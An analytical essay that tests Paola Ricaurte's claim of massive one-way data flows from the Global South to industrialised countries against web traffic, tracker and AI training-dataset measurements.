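# Data flows from the Global South to industrialised countries and the dependence they create

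## What Ricaurte claims and where the argument comes from

Data crosses national borders as web pages, user records, whole datasets, and the results of processing them. Some critical scholars argue that this traffic enriches a few industrialised countries at the expense of the Global South, the poorer and mostly formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The argument applies directly to artificial intelligence because AI models learn from training data, which includes text, images, sound, conversations with users, and the labels that human workers attach to such material.

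Paola Ricaurte, a media scholar at the Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, packed the whole charge into one sentence on page 731 of *Ethics for the majority world* (2022). ("Majority world" is her preferred name for the Global South.) Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, quotes it in full. Ricaurte holds that "massive unidirectional data flows from south to north" help to bring about "increasing wealth concentration in a few industrialised countries and their companies". They also feed "the production of poverty by expanding dispossession", and the outcome is "technological and epistemic dependence and global epistemic injustice". Taken apart, that makes five premises:

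1. Large flows of data run one way, from South to North.
2. These flows concentrate wealth in a few industrialised countries and their firms.
3. They dispossess the people and places that the data comes from.
4. They make the South technologically dependent, so that it relies on foreign technology it can neither replace nor reproduce at bearable cost.
5. They make the South epistemically dependent, so that it relies on others for knowledge, even about itself, that it cannot check or correct. Ricaurte counts this as an epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers.

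Ricaurte's own wording is looser than the list. She says that data flows "contribute" to concentrated wealth, which means only that they are one cause among several. Pointing to other causes, such as American venture capital or engineering talent, therefore does not refute her. But without some idea of how much data flows contribute, almost no evidence could refute the claim. She also speaks of poverty, which goes further than dispossession, because a village can lose control of its health records without anyone in it becoming poorer.

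Ricaurte's wording also leaves it unclear whether the dependence results from the data flows, the concentrated wealth or the dispossession. The dependence could instead cause the flows, since a country with no cloud industry of its own may have to send its data abroad.

### Datafication, algorithmisation, automation

The sentence is part of a larger argument about what Ricaurte calls hegemonic AI. In *AI Ethics for the majority world*, a talk that draws on the article, Ricaurte (credited there by her full surname, Ricaurte Quijano) explains the term as the AI that companies have popularised and that many people around the world use. According to the article's abstract, hegemonic AI does violence on a global scale through three processes.

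Datafication turns activities, bodies and environments into recorded data that someone can analyse and sell. Ricaurte links it to dispossession and to extraction, which means roughly that outsiders take data on terms the people concerned did not set. Algorithmisation puts software between people and the institutions that deal with them, so that sorting and ranking become a way of governing. Automation hands decisions to machines, and Ricaurte links it to violence, inequality and the "displacement of responsibility". She argues that together these processes produce worldwide orders of classification, and with them inequality of every kind, from economic to environmental.

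Ricaurte Quijano's later article, *Algorithmic assemblages of power* (2025), retells a song by Walter Ferguson, a calypso singer from the Costa Rican village of Cahuita. A computer led officials to believe that Ferguson had money and property, and they took away his pension. He knew the machine was wrong but could not reverse the result. The case shows what she means by algorithmic harm and lost responsibility, but nothing in it requires Ferguson's records to have left Costa Rica. A government can do all of this to its own citizens with its own files. Even strong evidence of automated injustice in a Southern country is therefore not yet evidence about data flows from South to North. The sentence on page 731 relies mostly on datafication, the process in which one party takes something from another.

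### The 2019 model

Ricaurte had developed the framework three years earlier in *Epistemologias de dados, colonialidade do poder e resistência* (2019), the authorised Portuguese translation of an article first published in English. The article begins with three assumptions behind the enthusiasm for big data: that data reflect reality, that analysing them yields the most valuable and accurate knowledge, and that the results lead to better decisions. She wants all three questioned. She worries that a way of knowing developed mainly in Western states, companies and research centres is now treated as the only serious one, and that people who refuse to produce data are shut out.

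Ricaurte's model traces colonial power across several domains and identifies what is captured in each. In the economy, it is data, the labour of working on data, and the markets for both. In politics, it is the state, through alliances between governments and technology companies and through laws made above the national level. Ricaurte also examines who owns knowledge and who defines its categories. The domain of being and feeling covers gender, race, language, emotion and biological data, while nature covers land, water, air, biodiversity and energy. Technical systems, from software to data centres, form the material base for the other domains.

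Ricaurte uses "data" in a much wider sense than personal data, and a far wider one than AI training data. She argues that the usual debate about what platforms learn from their users is too narrow and should also cover data from geophysical exploration and living organisms. In her model, a geological survey and a Facebook profile are both instances of capture, though they may have little else in common economically or legally.

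Alongside the domains, Ricaurte sets out four stages through which data passes, with the actors she has in mind at each.

| Stage | What happens | Actors Ricaurte names |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Platforms, data brokers and spyware gather data continuously, often in real time | Facebook, Apple, Equifax, Cambridge Analytica, NSO Group, Gamma International |
| Storage and access | Data centres and rented cloud infrastructure hold the data | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud |
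| Analysis | Statistics, machine learning and human labour turn it into profiles and predictions | Facebook, Amazon, Google, IBM, Palantir |
| Use | Customers apply the results in marketing, politics, health, banking, insurance and work | Governments, companies, agencies, universities |

The bottom row complicates the word "unidirectional", because Ricaurte describes non-Western countries as both supplying data and consuming the services of Western technology corporations. Customers in these countries receive the services they pay for, such as search results, cloud software or risk scores. The one-way claim therefore makes sense only if it concerns raw data, with processed products sold in the opposite direction, a pattern familiar from trade in cotton or copper. That claim is more defensible than a literal reading of the 2022 sentence, but it is a different claim, and counting the bytes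 that cross a border would not by itself confirm or refute it.

The claim that the flows are "massive" is no better supported. Ricaurte writes that Mexico is an attractive market for the firms that dominate the data economy, and she borrows a columnist's description of the country as a low-yield data mine, one that collects little data for its size and exploits even less. This seems to describe data that is still untapped, which fits a prediction about future extraction better than a report of huge flows already under way.

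### Coloniality without colonies

Ricaurte's argument is based on the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano's theory of the coloniality of power. Quijano used the term for the hierarchies of labour, knowledge and authority that colonial rule set up and that persisted after the colonies became independent. In Mollema's summary, Quijano saw this power controlling labour through capitalism, sex through the bourgeois family, authority through the nation-state, and relations between minds through Eurocentrism.

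The last item matters most for Ricaurte. Quijano objected that one group had presented its particular view of the world as universal reason, and the three assumptions about data that she identifies are a new case of this. A ministry that treats a prediction score as plain fact has accepted a standard of what counts as knowledge, and the people who can meet that standard are mostly abroad. The ministry need not be obeying any of them. Coloniality can therefore explain epistemic dependence even when nobody intends it, which is a strength of the concept.

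The concept is easily applied too broadly. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist of digital labour, warned in 2017 against treating every unequal relation between countries as neocolonial. He added that crude versions of the argument treat formerly colonised countries as incapable of change or agency. The warning is fair. An American firm's dominance of a market in Kenya shows an asymmetry of power, but the same firm may also dominate that market in Denmark. Calling the Kenyan case colonial therefore requires identifying something in it that the Danish case lacks.

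### Data colonialism

Nick Couldry of the London School of Economics and Ulises Mejias of the State University of New York at Oswego give the most developed answer. They and Ricaurte founded Tierra Común, a network of scholars and activists on decoloniality and data, so the agreement among the three is not independent confirmation. *Data Colonialism*, an early statement of the thesis, challenges the slogan that data are the new oil, because oil is already in the ground, whereas data do not exist until somebody arranges life so that it leaves a record. Couldry and Mejias call those arrangements data relations, and argue that they make the conversion of daily life into a data stream seem natural.

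Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, argue that data colonialism is literally colonial. Other writers had used the term as a metaphor and explained the extraction of data through capitalism. Couldry and Mejias reply that capitalism itself grew out of colonialism, because seized land, forced labour and plantation methods fed the industrial economies of Europe and North America. They propose that extracting value through data is a new appropriation on a par with the historical landgrab, and that it could make a new stage of capitalism possible, as the landgrab did for capitalism itself. Couldry and Mejias (2024) repeat the comparison in the title of *Today's colonial "data grab" is deepening global inequalities*.

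María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord objected in 2019 that datafication could not unfold in Latin America as it had in Europe and North America, because the region's informational infrastructure had lagged for half a century. They also argued that its methods were not colonial, because they lacked the brutal physical violence of colonialism, and that "data extractivism" would describe the process well enough.

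On infrastructure, Couldry and Mejias reply that China achieved intense datafication in less than fifty years, and that American companies are building the missing connections. This is a decent answer about where things are heading, but in giving it they concede a good deal about how much data the region was producing when Ricaurte first wrote. On violence, they reply that colonialism's methods always varied, and that its core is a vision of the world's resources as there for a particular few to claim. They accept that physical violence plays a smaller part in data colonialism than it did in historical colonialism.

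The reply on violence works only if appropriation is taking place, which is far less obvious for data than for land, because a record is still there after someone copies it. Ricaurte seems aware of this difficulty, since the slides for her talk, Ricaurte (2023), in *AI ethics for the majority world*, give the dictionary definition of "extract", including the sense of obtaining something from someone in the face of initial unwillingness. Most people who hand data to a platform show no visible unwillingness, so either the word does not fit them or, as the data colonialism thesis requires, their consent counts for less than it seems to.

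Couldry and Mejias also differ from Ricaurte on geography. They present a general theory of extraction which, they say, can apply "potentially anywhere (since human life is everywhere)", with the worst consequences where it overlaps with the legacy of historical colonialism. In this sense, even users in Ohio count as colonised. Couldry and Mejias also describe data colonialism as operating around two poles, China and the West. None of this contradicts Ricaurte, whom they count among the proponents of the thesis, but it gives little support to her claim that data flows from South to North. If companies appropriate life through data everywhere, that flow is only one of many.

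Michael Kwet's "digital colonialism" is closer to the sentence on page 731. Kwet treats the dominance of American technology companies in the Global South, especially southern Africa, as a direct continuation of economic imperialism. Couldry and Mejias find this too narrow because it could pass for ordinary surveillance capitalism in a neocolonial setting and barely covers Chinese firms. Those firms are major players, but Kwet's theory is clearer about direction than Couldry and Mejias's more general one.

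Some Latin American scholars think the data colonialism frame gets too much attention. Valente and Grohmann (2024) argue in *Critical data studies with Latin America* that the region's long tradition of social thought can explain datafication with more nuance than data colonialism does. Ricaurte already draws on one part of that tradition, and it changes her argument more than the slogan about North and South suggests.

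### Colonisers at home

In the 1960s the Mexican sociologist Pablo González Casanova asked why independence had changed so little for indigenous people. In *El colonialismo interno*, a reprint of his essay on the subject, González Casanova (2006) points out that nineteenth-century Latin American writers had already noticed that locally born elites replaced the Spaniards and the exploitation of indigenous people continued in the same form. He called this internal colonialism, the domination and exploitation of natives by natives. His later essay *Colonialismo interno (uma redefinição)* lists its features. The colonised live in a territory without a government of its own, the central government regulates their rights and economic situation, and they reach its highest posts only by assimilating. Most belong to a different culture and do not speak the national language.

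Ricaurte applies the idea to data. She argues that governments, technocrats and academics in non-Western countries adopt the dominant way of thinking about data and so colonise their own populations. In her account, governments contribute by writing the legal framework, using AI in public administration, hiring technology companies, buying surveillance products, running national digital agendas and training the workforce. She also includes public universities among the institutions involved. On this view, "digital inclusion" means connecting people the extraction system does not yet reach, many of them in indigenous communities whose views planners seldom ask for. In 2025 she added that using AI to govern majority-world countries also benefits local elites.

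This is the most persuasive part of the framework, partly because it answers Casilli. It treats Southern governments as agents with interests. When a ministry signs a contract that gives a foreign company access to citizens' records, the ministry gets something in return. Whether "the South" loses by the deal depends on whose gains and losses one counts. Musello belongs to a reading group on dependency theory, the Latin American school that explained poor countries' underdevelopment by the growth of rich ones. In *(Re)reading dependency*, Musello (2025) records Ricaurte's view that replacing foreign actors with local ones would not be nearly enough.

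The same thought has led some writers to redefine the Global South. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises work by the legal scholar Chinmayi Arun, who uses the term to cover "countless Souths". This definition includes refugees in Europe and North America, and separates elites in India, Mexico and China from the poor in those countries. Mollema adopts a similar definition and adds that oppressive elites in the South are part of the North.

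This definition probably describes who suffers more accurately than a map does, but it is close to useless for testing a claim about flows between countries, because nobody records traffic or revenue by degree of oppression. China shows why the choice of definition matters. Arun's summary treats it as a country of the Global South with a powerful elite. Mollema lists it beside Europe, North America and Russia as a place where the North is present, and Couldry and Mejias make it one of two poles of extraction. African data on a Chinese server is therefore a South–South flow on one reading and a clear case of extraction on another. The premise about the direction of flows should be tested using the geographical definition, with China named and treated separately.

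González Casanova also offers a variable for measuring colonialism, which the later literature mostly lacks. He objected that the legal definition of a colony ruled out statistical work on degrees of colonialism, and he proposed looking at monopoly instead. The dominant country keeps rivals away from the colony's resources, labour and markets, and it extends the monopoly to culture and information, so that all the colony's contact with the outside world passes through it. The tighter the monopoly, the more colonial the relation. For data, this suggests counting the buyers, cloud providers or platforms that a Southern government or company can realistically choose among. A country that sends abroad everything it records but can switch supplier next year is in a much better position than one that exports little data but has no alternative.

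### What kind of claim this is

Ricaurte theorises about data flows but does not measure them. The 2019 article develops an analytical model, and the one case it works through, a citizen's map of killings of women in Mexico, concerns data that the state fails to record rather than data leaving the country. She calls the 2025 article a "theoretical contribution". When she writes there that datafication and automation are deepening global inequalities, she cites a report by the United Nations trade and development body and her own earlier work. This is not a fault in theoretical work, but it means that her claim of massive one-way flows is not evidence that they exist, as a trade statistic might be.

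Figures could in principle settle the premises about the direction of data flows, the concentration of wealth and technological dependence. The premises about dispossession and epistemic injustice also require a moral judgement about whether the source had a claim to what others took.

Ricaurte might well object to assessing the argument one step at a time. Her model holds that knowing, being and feeling cannot be understood separately, and in 2025 she wrote that the harm hegemonic AI causes is inherent in it. But if that is so, a system that clearly benefited a poor country would not be evidence against the theory, because a defender could say that the system was not hegemonic. Assessing each step on its own at least leaves the argument open to correction. It also allows one part to be wrong while another is right. Wealth might accumulate in California for reasons that have little to do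 with data from the South, while the dependence is still real.

Ricaurte herself acknowledged the gap in the evidence in 2019. Writing about Chinese companies' disputes and alliances with Western ones over the markets of Africa and Latin America, she said that understanding these relationships required a more detailed map of data flows and of the infrastructure, industries and communities around them. In 2022 she described the flows as massive and unidirectional, but such a map would be needed to establish their size and direction.

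## Do data flows run one way?

The direction in which data crosses borders depends on the kind of data. Web content, such as a film or a news page, goes to whoever requested it. User records, such as which article a phone opened and when, go to advertising companies. Datasets go to whoever copies or buys them, and processed results, from credit scores to chatbot subscriptions, go to customers.

Ricaurte's claim is easiest to defend if it means that records and datasets go north while processed results come back. But most readers think of bytes when they see "massive", and if she meant bytes, she would be wrong about the direction for much of the South.

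### What bandwidth figures leave out

The usual measure of cross-border data is international internet bandwidth in use, meaning the volume of bytes that passes between countries. The *Digital Economy Report 2021* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, points out that this measure shows neither the direction of the flows nor their nature. A gigabyte of hospital scans sent from Recife to Boston counts the same as a gigabyte of American television sent the other way. The television is more likely, since video, social networking and gaming made up about 80% of all internet traffic, according to an estimate UNCTAD cites.

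"Massive" is a poor description of the data leaving Africa or Latin America if it means a large share of the world's bytes. According to UNCTAD's bandwidth figures, international traffic is concentrated on two routes, one between North America and Europe and the other between North America and Asia. Only about a fifth of people in the least developed countries used the internet in 2021.

Trade statistics do not fill the gap. UNCTAD separates raw data from "data products", the statistics, databases and insights that companies make from it. A data product sold abroad can enter the trade figures as a service. But when someone's browser in Malawi sends a record to an advertising company, the user issues no invoice, so no customs office or central bank counts the export. The official figures therefore cover data products much better than raw data, which Ricaurte's claim depends on.

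Network operators keep their traffic volumes confidential, so researchers have had to study data flows from the outside. They load web pages as if they were ordinary users in a given country, then work out where each part of the page came from.

### Content flows into poorer countries

Martin Thodi, a doctoral researcher at the University of Cape Town, wrote *Beyond the Homepage* for the Internet Society, a non-profit that wanted at least half of internet traffic in selected economies to stay local by 2025. The paper explains that earlier studies were misleading because they located only a site's main address. A Kenyan newspaper may keep its home page on a server in Kenya while the page's advertisements, videos and social media buttons come from Europe or the United States, and these often account for most of the data.

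Thodi drew a sample from the 1,000 most popular websites in each of 12 countries, covering different kinds of hosting. An automated browser loaded each site through a residential proxy, a home internet connection in the country concerned, so that the site would respond as it does to a local visitor. The browser logged every file it fetched. Thodi then located the server behind each file and weighted the results by file size. *Measuring Content Locality*, by Thodi, Barcellos and Phokeer, gives the full results, which are rounded here to whole percentages of bytes.

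| Country | From inside the country | From elsewhere in the region | From farther away |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 83 | 0 | 17 |
| Japan | 70 | 2 | 29 |
| Spain | 68 | 0 | 32 |
| Brazil | 67 | 2 | 30 |
| South Africa | 66 | 0 | 34 |
| India | 61 | 0 | 39 |
| Thailand | 44 | 25 | 31 |
| Vietnam | 20 | 13 | 67 |
| Egypt | 15 | 0 | 85 |
| Algeria | 13 | 0 | 87 |
| Tanzania | 10 | 44 | 46 |
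| Malawi | 3 | 62 | 35 |

Egypt and Algeria get most of their web content from European servers, so these bytes flow from North to South, the opposite of what a literal reading of Ricaurte would predict. Malawi also imports nearly all its content, but mainly from South Africa. The United States supplies 18% of Malawi's bytes, France 5%, and Belgium, the Netherlands, Britain and Germany about 8% between them. The countries also do not divide neatly into North and South, since Brazil and South Africa are almost level with Spain.

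The exact percentages may be unreliable because servers are hard to locate. Thodi and his co-authors used two methods to locate them. Content delivery networks, the companies that keep copies of popular files close to users, often put an airport code in their replies. This code is reliable but was available for only about half of the domains. For the rest, the researchers looked up the server's internet address in a location database. This works badly when a company gives the same address to many servers around the world, since the database may place a local server in California. Thodi and colleagues report that the two methods agreed 92% of the time for the United States but only 51% for Algeria, and that the four lowest scores were all for African countries. Egypt's true local share could well be higher than 15%.

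A more important limitation here is that the study measures what a page delivers but not what the browser sends back. This was a sensible choice, since Thodi wanted to know how far content travels, but the study could not have detected the flow Ricaurte is worried about.

### Records about users

That flow consists largely of requests to trackers, pieces of code through which an outside company learns who is visiting a page. Trackers are very common. HTTP Archive, a project that records how websites are built, found advertising domains on 59% of web pages and analytics domains on 52%.

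Prasad, Vora and colleagues (2026), in *RegTrack*, loaded the same 743 popular sites from eight places to find out where such requests go. From Mumbai, 26% of the requests to trackers stayed in India. The figure was 31% for Singapore, 55% for Paris and 56% for Frankfurt, counting the whole European Economic Area as home, and between 69% and 72% for the two American locations. Quebec had by far the lowest figure, 6.5%, although Canada is rich and industrialised and the other figures seem consistent with Ricaurte's argument. The pattern fits commercial distance from American infrastructure (not geographic distance, since Quebec borders the United States) better than a division between North and South.

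India is also the only Global South country in that comparison. Its 26% is probably too low, because Prasad and colleagues looked up each tracker's address through several services and counted a request as leaving the country if any of them returned a foreign location. They did not measure how much data each request carried or how sensitive it was.

Other measurements cover more of the South but count trackers without tracing where they send data. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, visited 525 globally popular sites from ten countries, including Brazil, India and South Africa. Tracking was heaviest in the United States and Australia, with averages of 11.7 and 11.2 tracker connections per site. Germany had 4.2 and Spain 5.3. The three Southern countries fell in between, so an American is tracked more per site than a South African. Yu and colleagues attribute the low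 European numbers to privacy law, which seems right, since the sites were the same everywhere.

Both of these teams used rented cloud machines, which websites can recognise and may treat differently from a person at home. Chouaki, Agarwal and Siby (2026) avoided this problem in *Where You Are Changes What You Get* by placing physical computers on local networks in Algeria, India, the United Arab Emirates, Germany and the United States. For any two of these countries, only 38% to 50% of global sites loaded the same set of trackers. One technique, which identifies a device partly by exposing its internet addresses, was 11 to 15 times as common for visitors from Algeria or the Emirates as for those from Germany or the United States. These differences are good reason not to extend the Indian result to Algeria, let alone to Malawi. The Algerian finding also suggests that counting trackers can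 miss how intrusive they are.

### The European comparison

Europe seems to be different. EU data protection law restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area unless the European Commission has approved the destination country's level of protection or other safeguards are in place. Gamero-Garrido, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU*, tested popular sites from 19 EU countries in 2022 and found that on average only 2.3% of the servers that answered European users were outside the approved area. For known trackers, the figure was 1.4%.

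This figure is not directly comparable with the 74% of Indian tracking requests that left the country. It measures the share of servers outside a whole list of approved countries, while the Indian figure measures the share of requests that crossed a single national border. Together, they therefore don't show that Europe keeps its data while India loses it.

The studies' methods also differ in ways that affect their results. A location database had placed many of the servers in unapproved countries, and Gamero-Garrido and colleagues sent 9,592 test signals to check. In 8,214 cases the reply came back too quickly to be typical of the supposed country, so they discarded those cases. After further timing tests and a check of the servers' names, 247 server addresses remained. Relying on the database alone would have made far more European data appear to go to unapproved countries. Prasad and colleagues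 took a majority vote among seven databases, which is better than trusting one but does not catch errors that most of them share.

The difference in strictness shows up within Europe. Prasad and colleagues found that nearly half of the tracking requests from Paris left the European Economic Area, and that about 11% left even when approved countries counted as home. By then the approved list included the United States, which was largely off it when Gamero-Garrido and colleagues collected their data. The results are so far apart that method probably explains much of the gap. The fairest comparison is between places that the same team measured in the same way. In that comparison, France keeps about twice as large a share of its tracking requests as India, though some thirty countries count as home for France.

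European law may explain less of this than it seems to. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues suspect that companies mostly put servers near their users anyway and so comply by default. Speed gives a company reason to have a server in Frankfurt whatever the law requires, but less reason to build one in Lilongwe.

### One page load in Malawi

Suppose somebody in Lilongwe opens a 3-megabyte news page. Based on the shares that Thodi and colleagues measured for Malawi, about 1.9 megabytes would come from South Africa, 550 kilobytes from the United States and 160 kilobytes from France. About 90 kilobytes would come from a server in Malawi, and most of the rest from other European countries.

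While the page loads, the browser also contacts trackers. None of the tracker studies above measured Malawi, so this estimate assumes ten trackers, close to the average of 9.7 that Yu and colleagues found outside the EU. It also assumes that each receives 2 kilobytes: the page's address, the time, the type of phone, an IP address that shows the phone's rough location, and an identifying number that the tracker stored on the phone during an earlier visit. In total, 2.9 megabytes come in from abroad and 20 kilobytes go out, a ratio of about 145 to 1. If the tracker records were ten times as large, the ratio would still be nearly 15 to 1.

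By volume, this page load is overwhelmingly an import, but volume is a bad guide to value. The article and its pictures already exist in many copies, and one more delivery changes nothing for the publisher except that someone may have seen an advertisement. The 20 kilobytes sent by the browser contain a record that nobody had before, of this person reading this page.

According to UNCTAD, individual data are worth almost nothing until somebody aggregates and processes them. A tracker that recognises the same phone on several hundred sites can infer the owner's income, health worries and politics, while the owner has only received several hundred pages and has nothing comparable to combine. Stored records may also answer questions that nobody has thought of yet, which UNCTAD compares to the value of holding an option. For Ricaurte's argument, the data users send therefore matter more than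 the much larger volume they receive.

Records from Malawi may still not be worth much money. An advertiser will probably pay less to reach a reader in Lilongwe than one in Ohio, because the Ohio reader has more to spend. Counting records would therefore overstate Malawi's contribution to anyone's profits, and counting bytes understates it.

Calling the exchange unidirectional is also odd, because the reader did get the page. Yu and colleagues describe the web's main business model as "content for data", which is a trade, though few readers know what data they give up. On that description, the complaint in this example should be about the terms of the trade rather than a one-way flow.

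### Where data is and who controls it

All of these measurements concern the country where a server stands. Ricaurte's argument is about power, so it is more relevant to ask who can decide to read the data, combine it with other data, sell it or delete it. Data stored in one country is often controlled from another.

For their South African measurements, Yu and colleagues rented a machine in Johannesburg from Google's cloud service. If a tracking company stores a record about a user in Soweto on such a machine, the record stays in South Africa, and a study of server locations would count it as domestic. Yet an American company runs the machine, and the tracking company may be American too. Ricaurte would surely regard this as extraction, but a map of data flows would not show it. It is also possible to overestimate foreign control. If a South African bank rents the same kind of machine, encrypts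 its files and keeps the only keys, Google's ownership of the hardware gives it rather little control over the contents.

South Africa's role as a regional hub raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Malawi receives 62% of its web content from there, so its largest data relationship appears to be with another African country. But Thodi and colleagues located the servers without identifying who owned them or who made the content. Much of what a server in Johannesburg delivers to Malawi could be copies of American or European material that a content delivery network keeps there for speed. The same doubt applies to South Africa's own local share of 66%, which measures how much content is stored nearby, regardless of who made it. Hosting abroad can also hide flows in the other direction. If a Malawian newspaper keeps its website on a server in Virginia, an American company can copy the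 entire archive without any data leaving Malawi at the time.

Data sometimes physically travels from North to South, the reverse of what Ricaurte describes. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues traced tracker requests from 13 EU countries to servers in India. India gains no obvious power from these records about Europeans, because in more than 80% of the cases the tracker belonged to Google.

Data can flow from South to North and still remain in the South, because it can be copied. A clinic in Nairobi might keep its patient records on its own computers and send a copy to an analytics company in Boston. Calling this flow "unidirectional" makes sense only if the company can use the data in ways the clinic cannot, such as comparing the clinic with a thousand others when the clinic can see only its own records. A law requiring a local copy would not change that difference.

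Researchers can measure who hosts data, which is one part of control, more reliably than where the data is located. In *Not All Roads Lead to Rome*, Singh, Ricci and Gamero-Garrido (2026) loaded websites in 14 countries of Europe and the Americas through four commercial VPNs, which make a user appear to be somewhere else. The choice of VPN changed which country a server seemed to be in, even when the user's supposed location stayed the same, but it made much less difference to which organisation hosted the server. The host does not always decide what happens to the data, as the bank in Johannesburg shows.

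The best evidence on control in poorer countries comes from government websites. In *The Empire Strikes Back (at Your Privacy)*, Singh, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) searched archived home pages from about 16,500 of these sites in 61 countries. By 2025, roughly half of the sites contained trackers from outside companies, and Google and Meta dominated. Bangladesh was among the most exposed countries, with trackers on between 80% and 95% of its government sites. Citizens can hardly choose a different ministry, so this tracking is closer to extraction than any tracking on news pages, although the government's own web staff installed the trackers.

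Australia and Singapore were in the same range as Bangladesh, while Germany, France and China had trackers on only about 6% to 12% of their sites. National wealth does not explain that ranking. Records about users do flow in one direction, to a small number of mostly American companies, but they come from Australia as well as Bangladesh. The lack of any flow in the other direction may be unique to the South. It is hard to imagine a Bangladeshi company collecting records from visitors to Australian ministries' websites.

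## Where AI training data comes from

AI developers get most of their training data from four sources other than the records that trackers collect. They copy the public web, license collections from publishers and platforms, keep what their own users type and post, and pay workers to label examples. Ricaurte's claim about the direction of data flows fits some of these sources much better than others. It fits the public web worst, which is also the source that outsiders can examine most closely.

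### The public web

Most developers of large language models start with the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages and lets anyone download them. The archive holds more than 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Common Crawl publishes the share of pages from each continent's internet domains, such as .ng for Nigeria and .br for Brazil. In the 2026 crawls up to March, African domains made up 0.61% of pages, South American ones 2.97%, Asian ones 8.89% and European ones 29.70%. Africa's share has more than doubled from 0.24% in 2016.

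About 45% of the pages have .com or .net addresses, which anyone can register, so a Lagos shop with a .com address does not count as African. The United States is almost absent from the count for the same reason. *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (2020) warns that counting by domain overrepresents countries such as Estonia, which use their own domain heavily, and underrepresents the United States, which does not.

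*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) looked up the server locations of 175,000 random pages from C4, a cleaned English-language portion of Common Crawl, and found that 51.3% of them, about 90,000 pages, were hosted in the United States. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria hosted 0.03% as many, or about 27 pages. (*Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) gives 3.4% as India's share of the whole corpus, but India's share works out at about 1.7%.)

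A server's location doesn't reliably show who wrote a website, just as it doesn't reliably show who controls user records. *AboutMe* (2024) instead uses the "about" pages of English-language websites to locate their authors. India ranks third by this method, after the United States and Britain, and South Africa ranks tenth. Nigeria has one of the largest English-speaking populations in the world, but even by this method it is not in the top ten.

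The crawl also seems to exaggerate the dominance of English. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* notes that 42% of the content in a late-2025 release was in English, followed by Russian at 6.5%. *www state of multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts English at only about 20% of all web pages, Chinese at 19% and Hindi at nearly 4%. If these rough estimates are anywhere near right, the South is less represented in the training data than on the web.

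### Who builds the datasets

Developers also use thousands of smaller, purpose-built datasets. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced 3,916 public ones to the organisations that released them. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh et al., 2024) reports that North American and European organisations account for 93% of the text, 61% of the hours of speech and 60% of the hours of video, while African and South American organisations account for less than 0.2% of each. The number of countries with at least one dataset keeps rising, but the audit found no significant change since 2013 in how concentrated the content is.

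The text figure covers datasets for post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions after it has learned from the bulk of web text. More importantly, the audit classifies datasets by where the organisation that built them has its headquarters. If a university in California records Yoruba speakers in Ibadan and publishes the recordings, the hours count as North American. Asian organisations account for 39% of speech, mostly because of one dataset, YODAS, which draws on YouTube. Its hours count as Asian wherever the speakers live.

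The audit is good evidence of who holds power over datasets, because whoever builds a dataset decides what goes into it and how to label it, and very few of those decisions happen in Africa or South America. But its figures are of little use for tracing data flows, since they would be much the same whether Northern universities collected vast amounts of material from the South or ignored the South entirely. Ricaurte's complaint is about the first case, which is nearly the opposite of the second.

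YouTube is an example of what a count of dataset builders can miss. It is the source of 71% of the video and 69% of the speech in the audit, which did not trace where uploaders live. People who upload videos keep their ownership rights, but YouTube's terms give Google a licence to use the videos for its business, which Longpre and colleagues think may include training AI models. The same terms forbid other companies to crawl the site. A comedian in Lagos who posts a sketch therefore licenses it to Google but not to Google's competitors. Some competitors have allegedly taken videos without permission, and video makers have sued OpenAI and Nvidia over it.

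It is even harder to tell where other licensed material, such as newspaper archives and stock photographs, comes from, because the contracts are usually private. Large Northern publishers probably get most of the money, since they have big archives and the lawyers to sell them, but this is a guess. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) reports that developers of the later proprietary models withheld the composition of their training data. Outsiders can only infer it roughly from how well a model performs in different languages.

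### Whom the pictures show

Captions provide information about a dataset's content as well as its builders. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) examines three large sets of English-captioned images that developers use to train image models. It covers 20 common subjects, such as houses, roads and wedding dresses. A language model identified the place names in each caption and matched them to countries, and a second program removed pictures that did not show the subject.

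Of the captions that named a place, 48.0% named somewhere in the United States, Britain or Canada, while 3.8% named somewhere in Africa and 1.8% somewhere in South America. A country's share correlated at 0.82 with the size of its economy, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. In the English part of Re-LAION, one of the three sets, it correlated at only 0.22 with income per person and 0.26 with population. The size of a country's economy seems to matter more than the wealth of its inhabitants, perhaps because so many pictures on the web are used to sell things.

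Dividing a region's share of the data by its share of the world's population shows how far it is from proportional representation. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal. The population shares below are rounded.

| Measure | Region | Share of data | Share of people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions naming a place (Basu and colleagues) | United States, Britain and Canada | 48.0% | 5.5% | 8.7 |
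| | South America | 1.8% | 5.3% | 0.34 |
| | Africa | 3.8% | 19% | 0.20 |
| Text by builder (Longpre and colleagues) | North America and Europe | 93% | 16.5% | 5.6 |
| | Africa and South America | under 0.2% | 24% | under 0.01 |

Relative to population, the three English-speaking countries appear in captions more than forty times as often as Africa. But comparing English captions with population puts South America at a disadvantage, because few Brazilians or Bolivians write in English. When Basu and colleagues examined Spanish captions, South America's share rose to 26.4%. Europe still had the largest share, at 40.9%, although Spanish-speaking South Americans outnumber Spaniards by more than four to one. Language therefore explains much of South America's absence, though apparently not all of it.

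More than half of the captions didn't mention a place, and for pictures of kitchens the share was above 80%. Nobody knows whether the pictures without a place in their caption have the same geographic distribution as the rest.

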